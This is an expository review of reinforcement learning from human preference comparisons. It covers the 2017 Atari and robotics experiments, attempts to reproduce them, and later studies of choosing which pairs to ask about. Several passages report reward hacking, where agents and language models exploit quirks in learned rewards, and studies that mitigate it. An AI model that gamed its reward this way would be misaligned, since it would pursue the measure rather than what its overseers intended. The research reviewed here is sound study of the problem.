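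Another of their grid worlds shows that an ensemble can do more than choose queries. It has two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original agent mostly stays there, so the outer room appears in few comparisons, and a neural network's reward predictions for it are close to guesswork. Some of these predictions are higher than any reward in the inner room, so a new agent that maximises predicted reward will head for those parts of the outer room.

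With a single predictor, some new agents did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with a return near zero. With the average of five predictors, every new agent did at least as well as the original across 20 runs. The predictors rarely make large errors on the same square, so averaging reduces the peaks in predicted reward. The ensemble made almost no difference to the original agent's score, so measuring only that score would have missed the benefit.

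Someone who needs only one working robot can keep the trained policy and discard the reward predictor. The predictor has to work for training a new policy only if the same comparisons will be reused for a larger network, a better learning algorithm or a robot with a different design. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose predictor fails at such retraining has learned a policy with the help of preferences and should not count as reward learning.

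The more recent *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) had better results with a different kind of reward, which adds a correction learned from comparisons to an imperfect hand-written formula. Each comparison pairs a full trajectory of the current agent with one from a separate reference policy. The learning rule mainly lowers the reward of bad behaviour that the formula overrated, and it leaves the formula mostly unchanged where its ranking already matches the judge's.

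Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then froze the repaired rewards and trained new agents from different random starting points in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing for diabetes. The new agents reached near-optimal results in all three. Training them for longer than the original agents improved results further in the pandemic task but worsened them in the diabetes task. The researchers recommend training a new agent for the same number of steps as the original.

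The hand-written part of the reward probably helps here, because it gives sensible rewards in situations that no comparison covers. A network trained only on comparisons has no such fallback. But the diabetes result shows that even a repaired reward can be accurate only for the range of behaviour reached in the original training, and an agent that optimises it for longer can go beyond that range.

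Recent work on language models suggests that repeated feedback helps but may not be enough. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied rounds of collecting new feedback, refitting the reward model (the reward predictor's counterpart for text) and training the language model again. Overoptimisation, in which the language model exploits quirks of the learned reward, tended to decrease from round to round, with diminishing gains. Restarting each round from the base model was reliable but left less flexibility for further optimisation. Models that started a round in other ways often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. The 2017 team trained its Atari predictor before letting the agent learn because of the same danger.

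In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained language models for clinical counselling and creative writing, and patterns that the reward model favoured spread to most of the responses. Retraining the reward model on the exploits they had discovered did not prevent the reward hacking, and its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 percent.

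Separate penalties for the exploits, which the system discovered and updated during training, reduced the hacking and allowed longer training. This fits the argument for responding to what the agent is doing now, but it counts against assuming that a reward model will learn every correction. The penalties also act only after an exploit starts to appear in the responses. The experiments covered one task at a time, and it isn't clear how far the results apply to video clips, where Ibarz's group found that online comparisons were enough.

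### Reproducing the system

The loop has many parts that can fail without obvious signs. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) describes rebuilding the 2017 system as a side project, which he planned to finish in three months but took about eight. Computing cost about $850, enough for 34 Atari runs at the $25 each that Christiano and colleagues estimated. He spent most of his working time debugging. Getting the system to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version.

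Rahtz's agents didn't learn for a couple of months because he had forgotten to normalise the screen images used to train the reward predictor, and the reward normalisation was also faulty. The predictor's accuracy on comparisons looked fine throughout. He found the cause almost by accident, when he noticed that the system worked much better if he gave it the difference between successive frames. Taking the difference sets the unchanging background to zero, so the improvement suggested a problem with normalisation.

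Accuracy can't be used to detect a fault in the size of the rewards, because it measures only how often the predictor gives the higher total to the clip that the judge preferred. Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the rankings unchanged, but it changes the size of the agent's learning steps and makes the entropy bonus negligible. Anyone building such a system should therefore inspect the predicted rewards themselves. Rahtz also recommends tracking the randomness of the policy, which he found a much more sensitive sign of progress than the score per episode.

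His other puzzling bug was that dropout switched off different parts of the network for each clip in a pair, when the predictor should process both clips in the same way. Fixing this broke the training completely, again with no visible change in accuracy.

Near the end of the project, Rahtz repeated a successful run in his simplest environment, where an agent learns to move a dot to the centre of a square. He kept the same settings but used different random seeds, which determine things like the network's starting weights, and only one of three runs succeeded.

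Three runs are too few to measure a success rate. If the true rate were one in three, all three runs would fail about 30 percent of the time, and a researcher could easily discard a system that works. A single success would be equally poor evidence that a change had helped. Christiano and colleagues averaged three to five runs in most of their synthetic experiments, but each of their benchmark results with human judges comes from a single run.

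## What the 2017 experiments found, task by task

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on fifteen benchmark tasks, hiding the true reward from the agent and using it to measure the results. They also taught three new behaviours that had no reward function, and judged those by eye. The new behaviours have no scores to compare, but they are closer to the method's intended use.

### The design

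Eight of the benchmark tasks use MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In five of them a body has to travel to the right: the Hopper, the two-legged Walker, the Swimmer, the Cheetah and the Ant. The other three are Reacher and two balancing tasks, one with a single pendulum and one with a double. The remaining seven are the Atari games BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

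For each task, the team trained agents on human comparisons, on synthetic comparisons and on the true reward itself.

| Source of the reward | Robotics tasks | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 700 comparisons, one run | 5,500 comparisons, one run |
| Synthetic judge | 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons, five runs each | Counts including 3,300 and 5,500, three runs each |
| True reward at every step | Five runs | Three runs |

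The gap between results with the synthetic judge and with the true reward shows how much performance an agent loses by learning its goal from comparisons. Results with human judges can differ from those with the synthetic judge because people make mistakes and may prefer behavior other than what the benchmark rewards.

The paper gives inconsistent numbers of synthetic comparisons for Atari. The sentence introducing the Atari curves lists 350, 700 and 1,400, the same counts as for the robots. This looks like a copying error, because the next lines attribute the results in BeamRider and Pong to 3,300 comparisons. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues published a table of the 2017 scores, which also lists 3,300 and 5,500 comparisons.

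Each task had only one human run, which limits what the experiment can show. If human and synthetic answers were equally useful, the human run would still have a one in six chance of beating all five synthetic runs on any given robotics task, and a 77 percent chance of doing so at least once in eight tasks. Claims about a single task therefore need a large gap or some independent reason to believe them. The pattern across many tasks is more reliable. The paper's own authors judged the clips for Reacher and Cheetah, so only six of the robotics results come from outside judges.

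### Simulated robots

With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched the average scores of agents trained on the true reward on all eight robotics tasks, but their training was less stable and their results varied more. A person who takes three to five seconds per answer can make 700 comparisons in 35 to 58 minutes.

Human answers were typically only slightly less effective than synthetic ones. Depending on the task, they ranged from equally efficient to half as efficient, where 700 human answers achieved about as much as 350 synthetic ones. The exception was the Ant, where the human run did much better than the synthetic ones.

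Each of these tasks has a simple reward, a formula in distances, positions and velocities that involves nothing more complicated than a square or a product of two quantities. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler model than a neural network could have learned these rewards. The robotics results therefore show that an hour of comparisons is enough to convey a simple goal to an agent that finds the movements itself. They don't show how many comparisons a complicated goal, such as cleaning a table properly, would take.

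With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This surprised the team, since the synthetic comparisons were all generated from the true reward.

### How a learned reward could beat the true one

In the reviews published by NIPS (2017), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer doubted this result, arguing that synthetic comparisons should do strictly worse than the reward they come from. That would be right if the agent only had to find out what the goal is. But it also has to learn how to reach the goal in a limited number of steps, and a less accurate reward can make that easier.

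Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was slightly better shaped, meaning that it guides the agent towards the goal in smaller steps. The predictor gives positive reward to any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. In Pong, for example, the true reward arrives only when someone wins a point, some time after the paddle hit that decided it. A clip can contain both the hit and the point, so hits are more common in preferred clips and the predictor learns to reward them. The agent then gets some reward as soon as it hits the ball.

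There is some evidence that the predicted reward can anticipate points. While reproducing the system, Rahtz noticed that the predicted reward in Pong seemed to be slightly positive whenever the agent hit the ball, although his comparisons came from a program that ranked clips only by points. OpenAI also published videos of human-trained agents with a bar showing the predicted reward, and describes the agents as anticipating rewards in Breakout and Pong.

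Both observations come from Atari, though, and the learned reward beat the true one across the robotics tasks. A running robot already receives its true reward at every step, in proportion to its speed, so shaping has less delay to remove. The training settings also differed. The team gave agents that learned from the predictor a bonus for acting randomly and put the predicted rewards on a standard scale, and either change might have helped. The paper reports no test of the true reward with the same bonus and scale, so the reviewer was right to ask for a more rigorous analysis.

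Another reviewer suspected that people judge clips by something closer to value than to reward, meaning that they count how promising the situation has become. The later work on regret by Knox and colleagues shows why this would produce a shaped reward. Leaving out discounting, potential shaping replaces the reward r for each step with

r + φ(next state) − φ(state)

where φ is any measure of how promising a state is. The natural choice for φ is V, the total reward that the best policy would collect from that state onwards. When nothing happens by chance, the shaped reward is then

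r + V(next state) − V(state)

This is the negative of the step's regret. A network learns this quantity from regret-based answers, so the learned reward already includes this shaping. Knox and colleagues note that researchers had identified this form of shaping in 1999 as particularly easy to learn from.

The argument applies only to human judges. The synthetic judge adds up the true reward within each clip and leaves out how promising the final state is, so regret can't explain why 1,400 synthetic comparisons worked so well.

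The Ant result has a more ordinary explanation, which is that the contractors' guide ranked standing upright above speed. The true reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but Christiano and colleagues found it less useful. Under the contractors' rule, no amount of speed could make up for lying down, but under a formula that adds up bonuses, enough speed could. The experiment therefore compared two scoring rules as much as it compared people with a program. A program following the contractors' rule might have done as well as the contractors.

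More recent results differ on whether learned rewards can beat hand-written ones. In *PRIMT* (2025), which trained agents on feedback from large pretrained models, the true reward gave the best results on every task, and the proposed method fell short by 1.9 to 17.3 percent. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people gave feedback in real time while agents learned Bowling and two other tasks. In the more complex tasks, rewards that combined several people's feedback by voting did better than rewards designed by experts. A learned reward has more room to improve on a hand-written one that guides the agent poorly, so neither result settles what happened with the robots in 2017.

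### Seven Atari games

The method had more difficulty matching true-reward training in Atari, and the results varied widely between games.

The method worked best in BeamRider, where the player shoots enemy ships, and in Pong. In both games, training on 3,300 comparisons from the synthetic judge matched or nearly matched training on the true reward. The Pong agents won by about 20 points on average, out of a possible 21.

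In Seaquest and Qbert, agents with the synthetic judge eventually came close to true-reward performance but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout they never reached it but still improved substantially, often passing the first level of Space Invaders and scoring 20 in Breakout, or 50 "with enough labels". The paper doesn't give the number of labels needed to score 50, but it was presumably more than 5,500, because Ibarz and colleagues list a score of 20 for both 3,300 and 5,500 comparisons.

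With human judges, the Qbert agent never got past the first level. The team blamed confusing clips, and later evidence partly supports this. Ibarz and colleagues found that a Qbert reward learned from people missed fine distinctions within a clip, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but matched the true reward well over 1,000 steps. Their human-trained agents, which had also learned from recordings of expert play, performed about as well as those trained with a synthetic judge. Human comparisons of short Qbert clips can therefore be useful, at least for training an agent that has also learned from expert play.

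The result was reversed in Enduro, where the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that steers at random almost never does this, so it rarely experiences the success it needs to learn from. Agents trained on the true reward struggled with this, and those trained on the synthetic judge's answers scored about zero. People, however, tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their answers did better than the agents trained on the true reward. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues describe its performance as superhuman.

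The announcement is also blunter about the failures, reporting that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, including Qbert and Breakout. The paper's more favourable results for Breakout come from runs with the synthetic judge, so the announcement may be referring to the runs with human judges.

On most games, training with human answers worked about as well as training with the same number of synthetic answers, or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human answers produced results similar to those from about 3,300 synthetic ones, or 40 percent fewer.

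Human mistakes could explain a discount of this size. If a judge is wrong 8 percent of the time, an answer that could have provided 1 bit of information provides at most 1 − h(0.08), or 0.60 bits. That error rate is realistic, but similar rates did little harm in most of the games that Ibarz and colleagues tested. So mistakes are probably only part of the explanation, and the contractors' irregular working hours may also have mattered.

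### The same games with a different learning algorithm

The 2017 agents learned to play with A2C, a synchronous version of the A3C algorithm. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues used a version of deep Q-learning (DQN) and published their scores next to the 2017 ones. All the agents in this table learned from a synthetic judge without seeing any expert play. The last column gives the average score of the expert game tester who recorded demonstrations for Ibarz and colleagues' other experiments.

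| Game | A3C, 3,300 comparisons | A3C, 5,500 | DQN, 3,400 | DQN, 6,800 | Expert tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 38 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 641 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 | −8 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 | 74,374 |

The choice of algorithm can matter more than the number of comparisons. DQN did far better in Breakout and Enduro, A3C did better in BeamRider, and the two were close in Pong and Seaquest. In Qbert, DQN did better with the smaller number of comparisons and A3C with the larger.

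In Enduro, DQN scored 1,600 with a judge that gave no credit for almost passing a car, so the comparisons themselves contained enough information to learn the game. Human encouragement helped the 2017 agent because it could not discover overtaking on its own, but DQN learned to overtake without that help.

More comparisons didn't always raise the score. With DQN, doubling them lowered the scores in BeamRider and Qbert. Some of this is probably due to variation between runs. In Breakout, for instance, Ibarz and colleagues found that the score depended greatly on whether the agent discovered how to tunnel through the wall of blocks and bounce the ball behind it.

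The table compares two whole systems, so it can't isolate the effect of the algorithm. The 2018 agents used one reward predictor rather than the 2017 agents' three, chose their queries at random, and kept old comparisons that the 2017 system discarded. With the full schedule, they also had 24 percent more comparisons.

In Seaquest, the 2017 agents scored about 1,200, close to the level of agents trained on the true reward. The tester averaged more than sixty times as much. Because the agents trained on the true reward also learned the game badly, coming close to their score shows only that the learned reward wasn't the main obstacle.

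Ibarz and colleagues also compared learned and true rewards for agents that started from the tester's demonstrations. Agents trained on the learned reward scored higher in two of the nine games, Pong and Private Eye, and lower in the other seven. In Seaquest, they scored 500, against 12,400 with the true reward. Any benefit from better shaping in the learned rewards was usually too small to make up for their errors.

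Their human judges also tried to encourage useful behaviour. Human answers worked better than synthetic ones only in BeamRider, and were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, the judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball because the restart gave it an easy hit. A small reward for hitting the ball may help an agent learn Pong, as Rahtz's observation suggests, but a large one replaces the goal of winning points.

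### New behaviours

For the new behaviours, Christiano and colleagues kept the settings from the benchmark tasks and answered the queries themselves.

| Behaviour | Comparisons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper doing backflips | 900, in under an hour | Flips consistently, lands upright and repeats |
| Cheetah running on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Moves forward while standing on one leg |
| Enduro car keeping level with others | About 1,300 | Stays almost exactly level for a substantial part of the episode |

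Teaching the backflip through comparisons took less than half as much human time as writing a formula by hand. Someone who dislikes the flip a formula produces has to work out which term or weight to change and then train the robot again, while someone comparing clips only has to keep picking the better one as training continues. But anyone can read the formula and reuse it without extra work, whereas the learned reward is a network whose quality depends on what the judge happened to see.

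Enduro normally rewards overtaking, but in this task the car must neither overtake nor fall behind. An agent that had somehow learned to pursue the ordinary score would do badly, so the result is good evidence that the comparisons determined the behaviour. But changes in the background confused the agent. Enduro's scenery and weather change during the race, and the reward predictor had evidently not learned to ignore them.

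Rahtz reproduced this behaviour with his own answers, in a version of the game that ended before the weather could change. This took about two and a half hours, including an hour to collect the first 500 comparisons. His simpler system had a single reward predictor, asked questions at a constant rate and used only dropout to prevent overfitting, so the behaviour doesn't depend on every detail of the 2017 design.

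He also questioned whether the network had learned any general idea of keeping level. By the end, his answers covered nearly every position the car could have on the track, so the network might have just memorised which positions he liked. Memorising is good enough for a game with so few relevant situations, but it wouldn't work for a robot in an ordinary kitchen.

The evidence for all three behaviours is a set of videos. Christiano and colleagues don't report how many attempts they made or how often training failed, and they didn't ask anyone else to rate the results. A failed backflip is easy to recognise, so the videos are enough to show that the method can work, but not how reliably. The failed repeat runs in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* are a reason for caution.

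### How much feedback, and at what price

A full Atari run used 5,500 pairs of clips with 25 steps in each clip. That makes

5,500 × 2 × 25 = 275,000 steps

out of 50 million, or 0.55 percent. This supports the paper's figure of less than 1 percent, while the 0.1 percent in DeepMind's announcement is again too low. In playing time, the judges saw about 5 hours out of 926.

The share of the agent's experience that people saw wasn't below 1 percent in every task. Teaching the Enduro car to keep level with other cars took 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames. The clips contained 65,000 steps, which is at least 1.6 percent of the experience, and more if the 4 million includes the frames that the agent skips between decisions. The share is small in the benchmark games partly because those agents trained for so long.

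Christiano and colleagues also write that a learned reward cuts the required interaction with people by a factor of roughly a thousand. That estimate lies between two ratios from a full Atari run, in which people watched about one in every 180 steps and gave about one answer for every 9,000 steps.

An agent trained on the true reward receives a reward value at each of its 50 million steps. Ibarz and colleagues therefore argue that a fair comparison would let it see the reward on only 1 percent of those steps. They expect it would then perform very poorly, but they don't publish results for this.

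The cost estimate is based on 5,000 comparisons, or roughly five hours of work, which comes to about $36 at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. The computing took about a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card. The team estimated that this cost about $25, based on a rental price of $700 a month.

The labour estimate is slightly low. At the reported three to five seconds per answer, 5,500 comparisons take 4.6 to 7.6 hours and cost $33 to $55. The estimate also leaves out the researchers' time, the preparation of instructions and any failed runs.

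Christiano and colleagues conclude from these prices that further reductions in the number of comparisons would already bring diminishing returns. Halving the number would, by their figures, save $18 of the $61 total. But the conclusion depends on using judges who earn the minimum wage and need only a few minutes' preparation. If the task required a specialist at $100 an hour, the same five hours would cost $500, twenty times as much as the computing, and halving the number of comparisons would save $250 per run.

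## Whether asking about uncertain pairs saves labels

Christiano and colleagues hoped to learn more from each comparison by asking about pairs on which their predictors disagreed. The fair test is to train a second agent on the same number of randomly chosen comparisons. Random selection is a stronger baseline than it sounds because it requires no extra computation, rarely fills a batch with near-copies of one clip, and yields pairs that reflect the agent's behavior.

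Most studies report how well the agent performs after a fixed number of comparisons, rather than how many comparisons the rule saves. If performance hardly changes between 700 and 1,400 comparisons, a rule that slightly improves performance at 700 might save hundreds of comparisons, but if performance is still rising steeply, the same improvement might save only a few dozen.

### The 2017 ablations

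The 2017 team ran two relevant ablations. The first kept the system's three predictors and averaged their rewards, but picked queries at random. The second used a single predictor and also picked queries at random, because measuring disagreement requires more than one predictor. The difference between the full system and the first ablation is therefore the effect of selection, and the difference between the two ablations is the effect of averaging. The synthetic judge answered all the queries. Each robotics task had 700 comparisons and five runs, and each Atari game had 5,500 comparisons and three runs.

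The team published the results as learning curves and did not give a number for the size of the effect in any task. Their only comment on selection is that it made performance worse in some tasks. Gleave and Irving later summarised the curves in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* as showing better sample efficiency in around three quarters of the tasks, with large differences between environments.

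If three quarters means 11 of the 15 benchmark tasks, the result is suggestive but not conclusive, because a rule that made no difference would do better in at least 11 tasks about 6 percent of the time. The count also doesn't include the size of each gain or loss, so a few large losses could outweigh many small gains.

In these runs, disagreement between the predictors could usefully guide the choice of at most 525 of the 700 robot comparisons, because the first quarter used clips from an untrained policy, before the predictors had learned anything. In Atari, it could guide about 5,000 of the 5,500.

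Where the rule did harm, the cause could be redundant batches or disagreement about behaviour that the agent was about to abandon. The paper doesn't say which problem affected which tasks.

### Later tests with games and robots

A year later, Ibarz and colleagues tried the ensemble's uncertainty estimates in their own Atari system. They found no improvement over uniform sampling, and the ensemble slowed reward predictor updates. They went back to a single predictor and random clips for all their published experiments.

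The paper reports this result in one sentence, without scores, the number of runs or a list of games, so readers can't tell whether a modest gain would have been noticed. But three of its six authors had also worked on the 2017 paper. They had good reason to keep the rule if it worked, and it had already been tested on six of their nine games.

Results were more favourable on simulated robots. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues compared three rules for choosing pairs: random selection, disagreement among three predictors, and the entropy of one predictor's answer. They ran each rule ten times, using a program that never made mistakes to judge the clips.

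| Task | Effect of the two uncertainty rules |
|---|---|
| Quadruped (four-legged walking) | Better than random |
| Walker, Cheetah | No gain |
| Robot arm: closing a drawer, opening a window | Little difference |
| Robot arm: four harder tasks, such as sweeping an object into a hole | Generally better than random |

Lee's group concluded that selection helps on complex tasks. Another possible explanation is batch size. The Quadruped runs collected 70 comparisons at a time, while the Walker and Cheetah runs collected 140. Smaller batches let the system update its predictors more often between choices, which should make selection work better. The robot-arm results count against this explanation. All four robot-arm tasks used the same batch size, but the uncertainty rules tended to help only on opening a door and pressing a button, and not on closing a drawer or opening a window.

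The test on the walking robots also allowed a generous 1,400 comparisons, enough for PEBBLE to match an agent trained on the true reward. If random queries are enough to learn an easy task, a selection rule can't improve the final result, but it might reach that result with fewer comparisons. A test on Walker with 200 or 400 comparisons would better show whether choosing uncertain pairs saves labels.

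Lee and colleagues tested the Quadruped again in *B-Pref*, also with ten runs per rule, using budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons. Both uncertainty rules beat random selection. Coverage rules, which aim for a varied set of pairs, did not beat it and slowed the system down. The hybrid rules did worse than uncertainty alone.

Choosing varied queries may have failed to help because of how the program measured the difference between two queries. It joined the robot's states from both clips in each query into one long list and took the distance between the lists. Swapping a query's left and right clips changes this distance, although the question stays the same. The distance also gives every joint angle equal weight, whether or not it matters to the task.

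One experiment in *B-Pref* used a judge that answered "tie" whenever two clips were nearly equal. The uncertainty rules led to more ties than random selection but still produced better walking. A tie can be informative because when one predictor strongly favours the left clip and another the right, it corrects both. In the same benchmark, Quadruped agents learned better from a judge who could declare ties than from one who always had to name a winner.

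These experiments are the best evidence that disagreement can help in control tasks, but they are not independent because they share three authors, a learning algorithm and a robot. Lee's group also published the results as graphs and did not state how many comparisons the rules saved.

The judge was a program in the 2017 ablations and in both of Lee's studies. Some of the simulated judges in *B-Pref* made errors, but the one that made accidental mistakes did so on 10 percent of pairs, easy or hard. People make more mistakes on close calls, and an uncertainty rule may send them more close calls. Tests with a constant error rate therefore miss what seems the most likely drawback of selecting uncertain pairs for human judges, which is that more of the labels will be wrong.

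### From clips to text

With language models, the judge compares two responses to the same prompt instead of two clips. The comparisons are used to train either a separate reward model or, in direct preference optimisation (DPO), the language model itself.

Comparing texts takes much longer than comparing clips. Gleave and Irving estimate that comparing a pair of summaries takes five minutes, so the about 100,000 comparisons behind an early summarising system would take over four years of full-time work. They therefore tested in 2022 whether an ensemble could pick better questions for training a reward model.

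They used about 93,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries that people had already compared. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 pairs at random, used a selection rule to choose one, and looked up the recorded answer, until it had 4,096 answers. They ran each rule five times with the same budget. The rules were random selection, the variance rule from 2017, choosing the pair for which a single prediction was closest to 50%, and Thompson sampling, which picks a member of the ensemble at random and follows that member's predictions.

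No rule did significantly better than random, either with all 4,096 answers or with 1,024. The same was true when the researchers tested the reward models on summaries of news articles.

The selection rules could differ by only about 12 percentage points. The model had 417 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and even with the full training set it agreed with people on only 62 percent of test pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Gleave and Irving also point out that choosing among existing pairs may understate the value of selection, since a system that wrote new summaries could produce more informative pairs.

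To find out what had gone wrong, they replaced the people with a model trained on all the human answers. This gave them the exact probability of each answer, so they could measure how far the ensemble's prediction was from that probability. They then checked whether its members disagreed more on the pairs where the prediction was further off. The rank correlation between the variance of the members' predictions and the error was 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36, with 42. Even then, the variance explained only about 13 percent of the variation in error.

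Even with a correlation of 0.36, the rule should have picked somewhat more useful pairs than chance. If variance and error both followed a bell curve, the highest-variance pair out of 16 would have an error about 0.64 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.77 if the errors were known perfectly. The rule made no visible difference, which suggests that weak uncertainty estimates were only part of the trouble.

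### Uncertain pairs or unequal pairs

The largest recent comparison suggests that uncertainty may be the wrong criterion for choosing pairs. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each of about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, they used a rule to choose two of the 30 answers, and a large language model judged which was better. They then used the comparisons both to fine-tune a model with DPO and to train a reward model.

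Their rules use an ensemble's average reward r for each answer and its spread s. From these they calculate a highest and a lowest plausible probability that answer 1 beats answer 2:

P_high = σ((r₁ + βs₁) − (r₂ − βs₂))

P_low = σ((r₁ − βs₁) − (r₂ + βs₂))

Here σ is the function that turns a difference in reward into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and β sets how cautious the estimate is. InfoMax picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome, measured by the largest P_high − P_low. The team's rule, DeltaUCB, picks the pair that could plausibly have the biggest gap in quality, measured by the largest P_high.

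When β is 1, a pair of answers that both have a reward of 1 and a spread of 1 has a P_high of 0.88 and a P_low of 0.12. A pair with rewards of 3 and 0, and a spread of 0.5 for each answer, has a P_high of 0.98 and a P_low of 0.88. InfoMax selects the first pair, while DeltaUCB selects the second, even though its winner is fairly predictable.

| How the rule chooses the two answers | Gain after fine-tuning | Gain for the reward model |
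|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that may each be the best (double Thompson sampling) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Probable best against probable worst (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Always the same large and small model, with no judge (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Gains are relative to the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1. The first column is the average gain on four benchmarks, and the second is the gain on a benchmark for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as noise.

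For fine-tuning, asking about the most uncertain pair was worse than choosing at random. Rules designed to pick unequal pairs did much better, and with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons they outperformed random selection with 60,000. Little of this gain depends on asking the right question, as the last row shows. DeltaQwen assumes that a 32-billion-parameter model writes better answers than a 0.6-billion-parameter one, and it did best of all without any judgements. However, it did much worse with two alternatives to DPO, so the result doesn't carry over to every training method.

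The second column is closer to the problem with video clips, where comparisons are used only to fit a reward predictor. There the uncertainty rule was ahead of random selection by 0.019, just under the team's threshold, and DeltaUCB was ahead by 0.061. Active selection needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full dataset collected without it, a saving of about a third, compared with five sixths or more for fine-tuning.

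The 30 models differed greatly in ability, so a rule for choosing pairs with large gaps could find them. There may be few such pairs among clips from a single agent late in training.

### The same rule with opposite results

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on answers from the model being trained, which is closer to the 2017 loop. The study trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and used several other models as judges. Each setting had three runs, and the selection rule and the random baseline had the same number of labels.

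Their rule first keeps the prompts on which the model's answers are least predictable, then selects from those the pairs with the largest gap in reward, as estimated by the model being trained. This is quite different from ensemble disagreement, because the second stage favours pairs in which the model already scores one answer well above the other.

Random selection produced a higher average win rate against the starting model than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, judge and task in the published tables, including all six with judges from the GPT-5 family, the strongest in the study. In one of those six, a 1.7-billion-parameter model won 85 percent of comparisons after random selection and 66 percent after active selection. In another of the six, a 7-billion-parameter model won 49 percent after active selection, making it slightly worse than the starting model.

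Active selection looked safer in some runs. When a 2-billion-parameter model was trained on harmlessness with two of the weaker judges, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 and 12 percentage points with random selection but barely changed with active selection. The drops varied enormously between runs, as they would if training had collapsed in some runs and gone well in others. Three runs are too few to establish that active selection prevents such collapses. On a set of general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model lost 9 points on average with active selection and none with random selection.

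The results for large gaps seem to conflict, since Melikidze's group gained from them and Oh's did not. The DPO loss offers a possible explanation. For a pair in which the model being trained already favours the winner by a margin m, the size of the update is proportional to

1 − σ(m)

This is 0.5 when m is 0 and 0.05 when m is 3. The model learns very little from a pair with a large margin if the judge agrees with it. Oh's rule used margins from the model being trained, so it tended to pick such pairs. Melikidze's rules used margins from a separate ensemble and from answers by other models, so the model being trained had often not learned to tell the two answers in a pair apart.

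A pair with a large predicted margin is valuable when the judge disagrees with the prediction, because the update is then close to its maximum. This may be why a very similar rule did well on reasoning problems in *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), which compared several ways of choosing pairs over four rounds of labelling. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model went from 23.5 percent correct to 34.6 percent with random selection, 36.6 percent with an entropy rule, 37.3 percent with a rule that favours confident preferences, and 39.4 percent with both rules combined.

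The combined rule scored 35.9 percent after three rounds, more than random selection scored after four, so it saved at least a quarter of the labels here. Mathematics suits this kind of selection because an answer is right or wrong, so the judge can show that a confident preference was mistaken, and differences in taste add little noise.

Even so, the advantage wasn't consistent. After the first round on a set of harder competition problems, random selection scored 11.4 percent, and no other rule did better. Xu and colleagues' own method reached 43.6 percent on the school problems, but it also trains on pairs the model labelled itself and on new problems the model wrote, so its lead over random selection can't be credited to the choice of questions.

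### Why the results differ

The ensemble members in the robot experiments started out more different from one another than those in the language experiments. The 2017 predictors were small networks trained from scratch with different random starting weights, so each could fit the same human answers with a different reward function. Gleave and Irving started every member from the same pretrained language model and gave each only a new final layer. They suspect that the members stayed too similar to disagree where they were wrong. Melikidze and colleagues shared even more between members, using small networks that all took the same frozen features from one model as input. If those features don't capture a difference between two responses, no member can detect it.

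Pretraining lets a reward model learn from few comparisons, but staying close to the pretrained model makes the ensemble's members alike. Gleave and Irving suggest training several smaller language models separately, and they estimate from their curves that thousands of members might be enough with the present approach. Both options would take a lot of compute.

Noise in the answers is a second reason. In the summary data, some pairs were nearly a matter of taste and others had an obvious winner. A rule that looks for total uncertainty selects the pairs that are matters of taste, and Gleave and Irving believe this is why their single-model rule failed. In the robot experiments with a perfect judge, the same type of rule worked as well as choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement, because the answers had no noise and the only uncertainty came from what the model had not learned. An ensemble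 is supposed to separate this kind of uncertainty from noise, but it can do so only if its members disagree because of what they have not learned.

The benefit also depends on how rare the informative pairs are. The 2017 system showed the judge one in ten of its candidate pairs. At that rate, if 5 percent of candidates are informative, a perfect rule could raise the share of informative pairs the judge sees from 5 percent, the average under random selection, to 50 percent. If half of the candidates are informative, a perfect rule can at most double the share. Oh and colleagues think informative pairs are common among the answers a capable language model produces during training, so a random pair is usually good enough.

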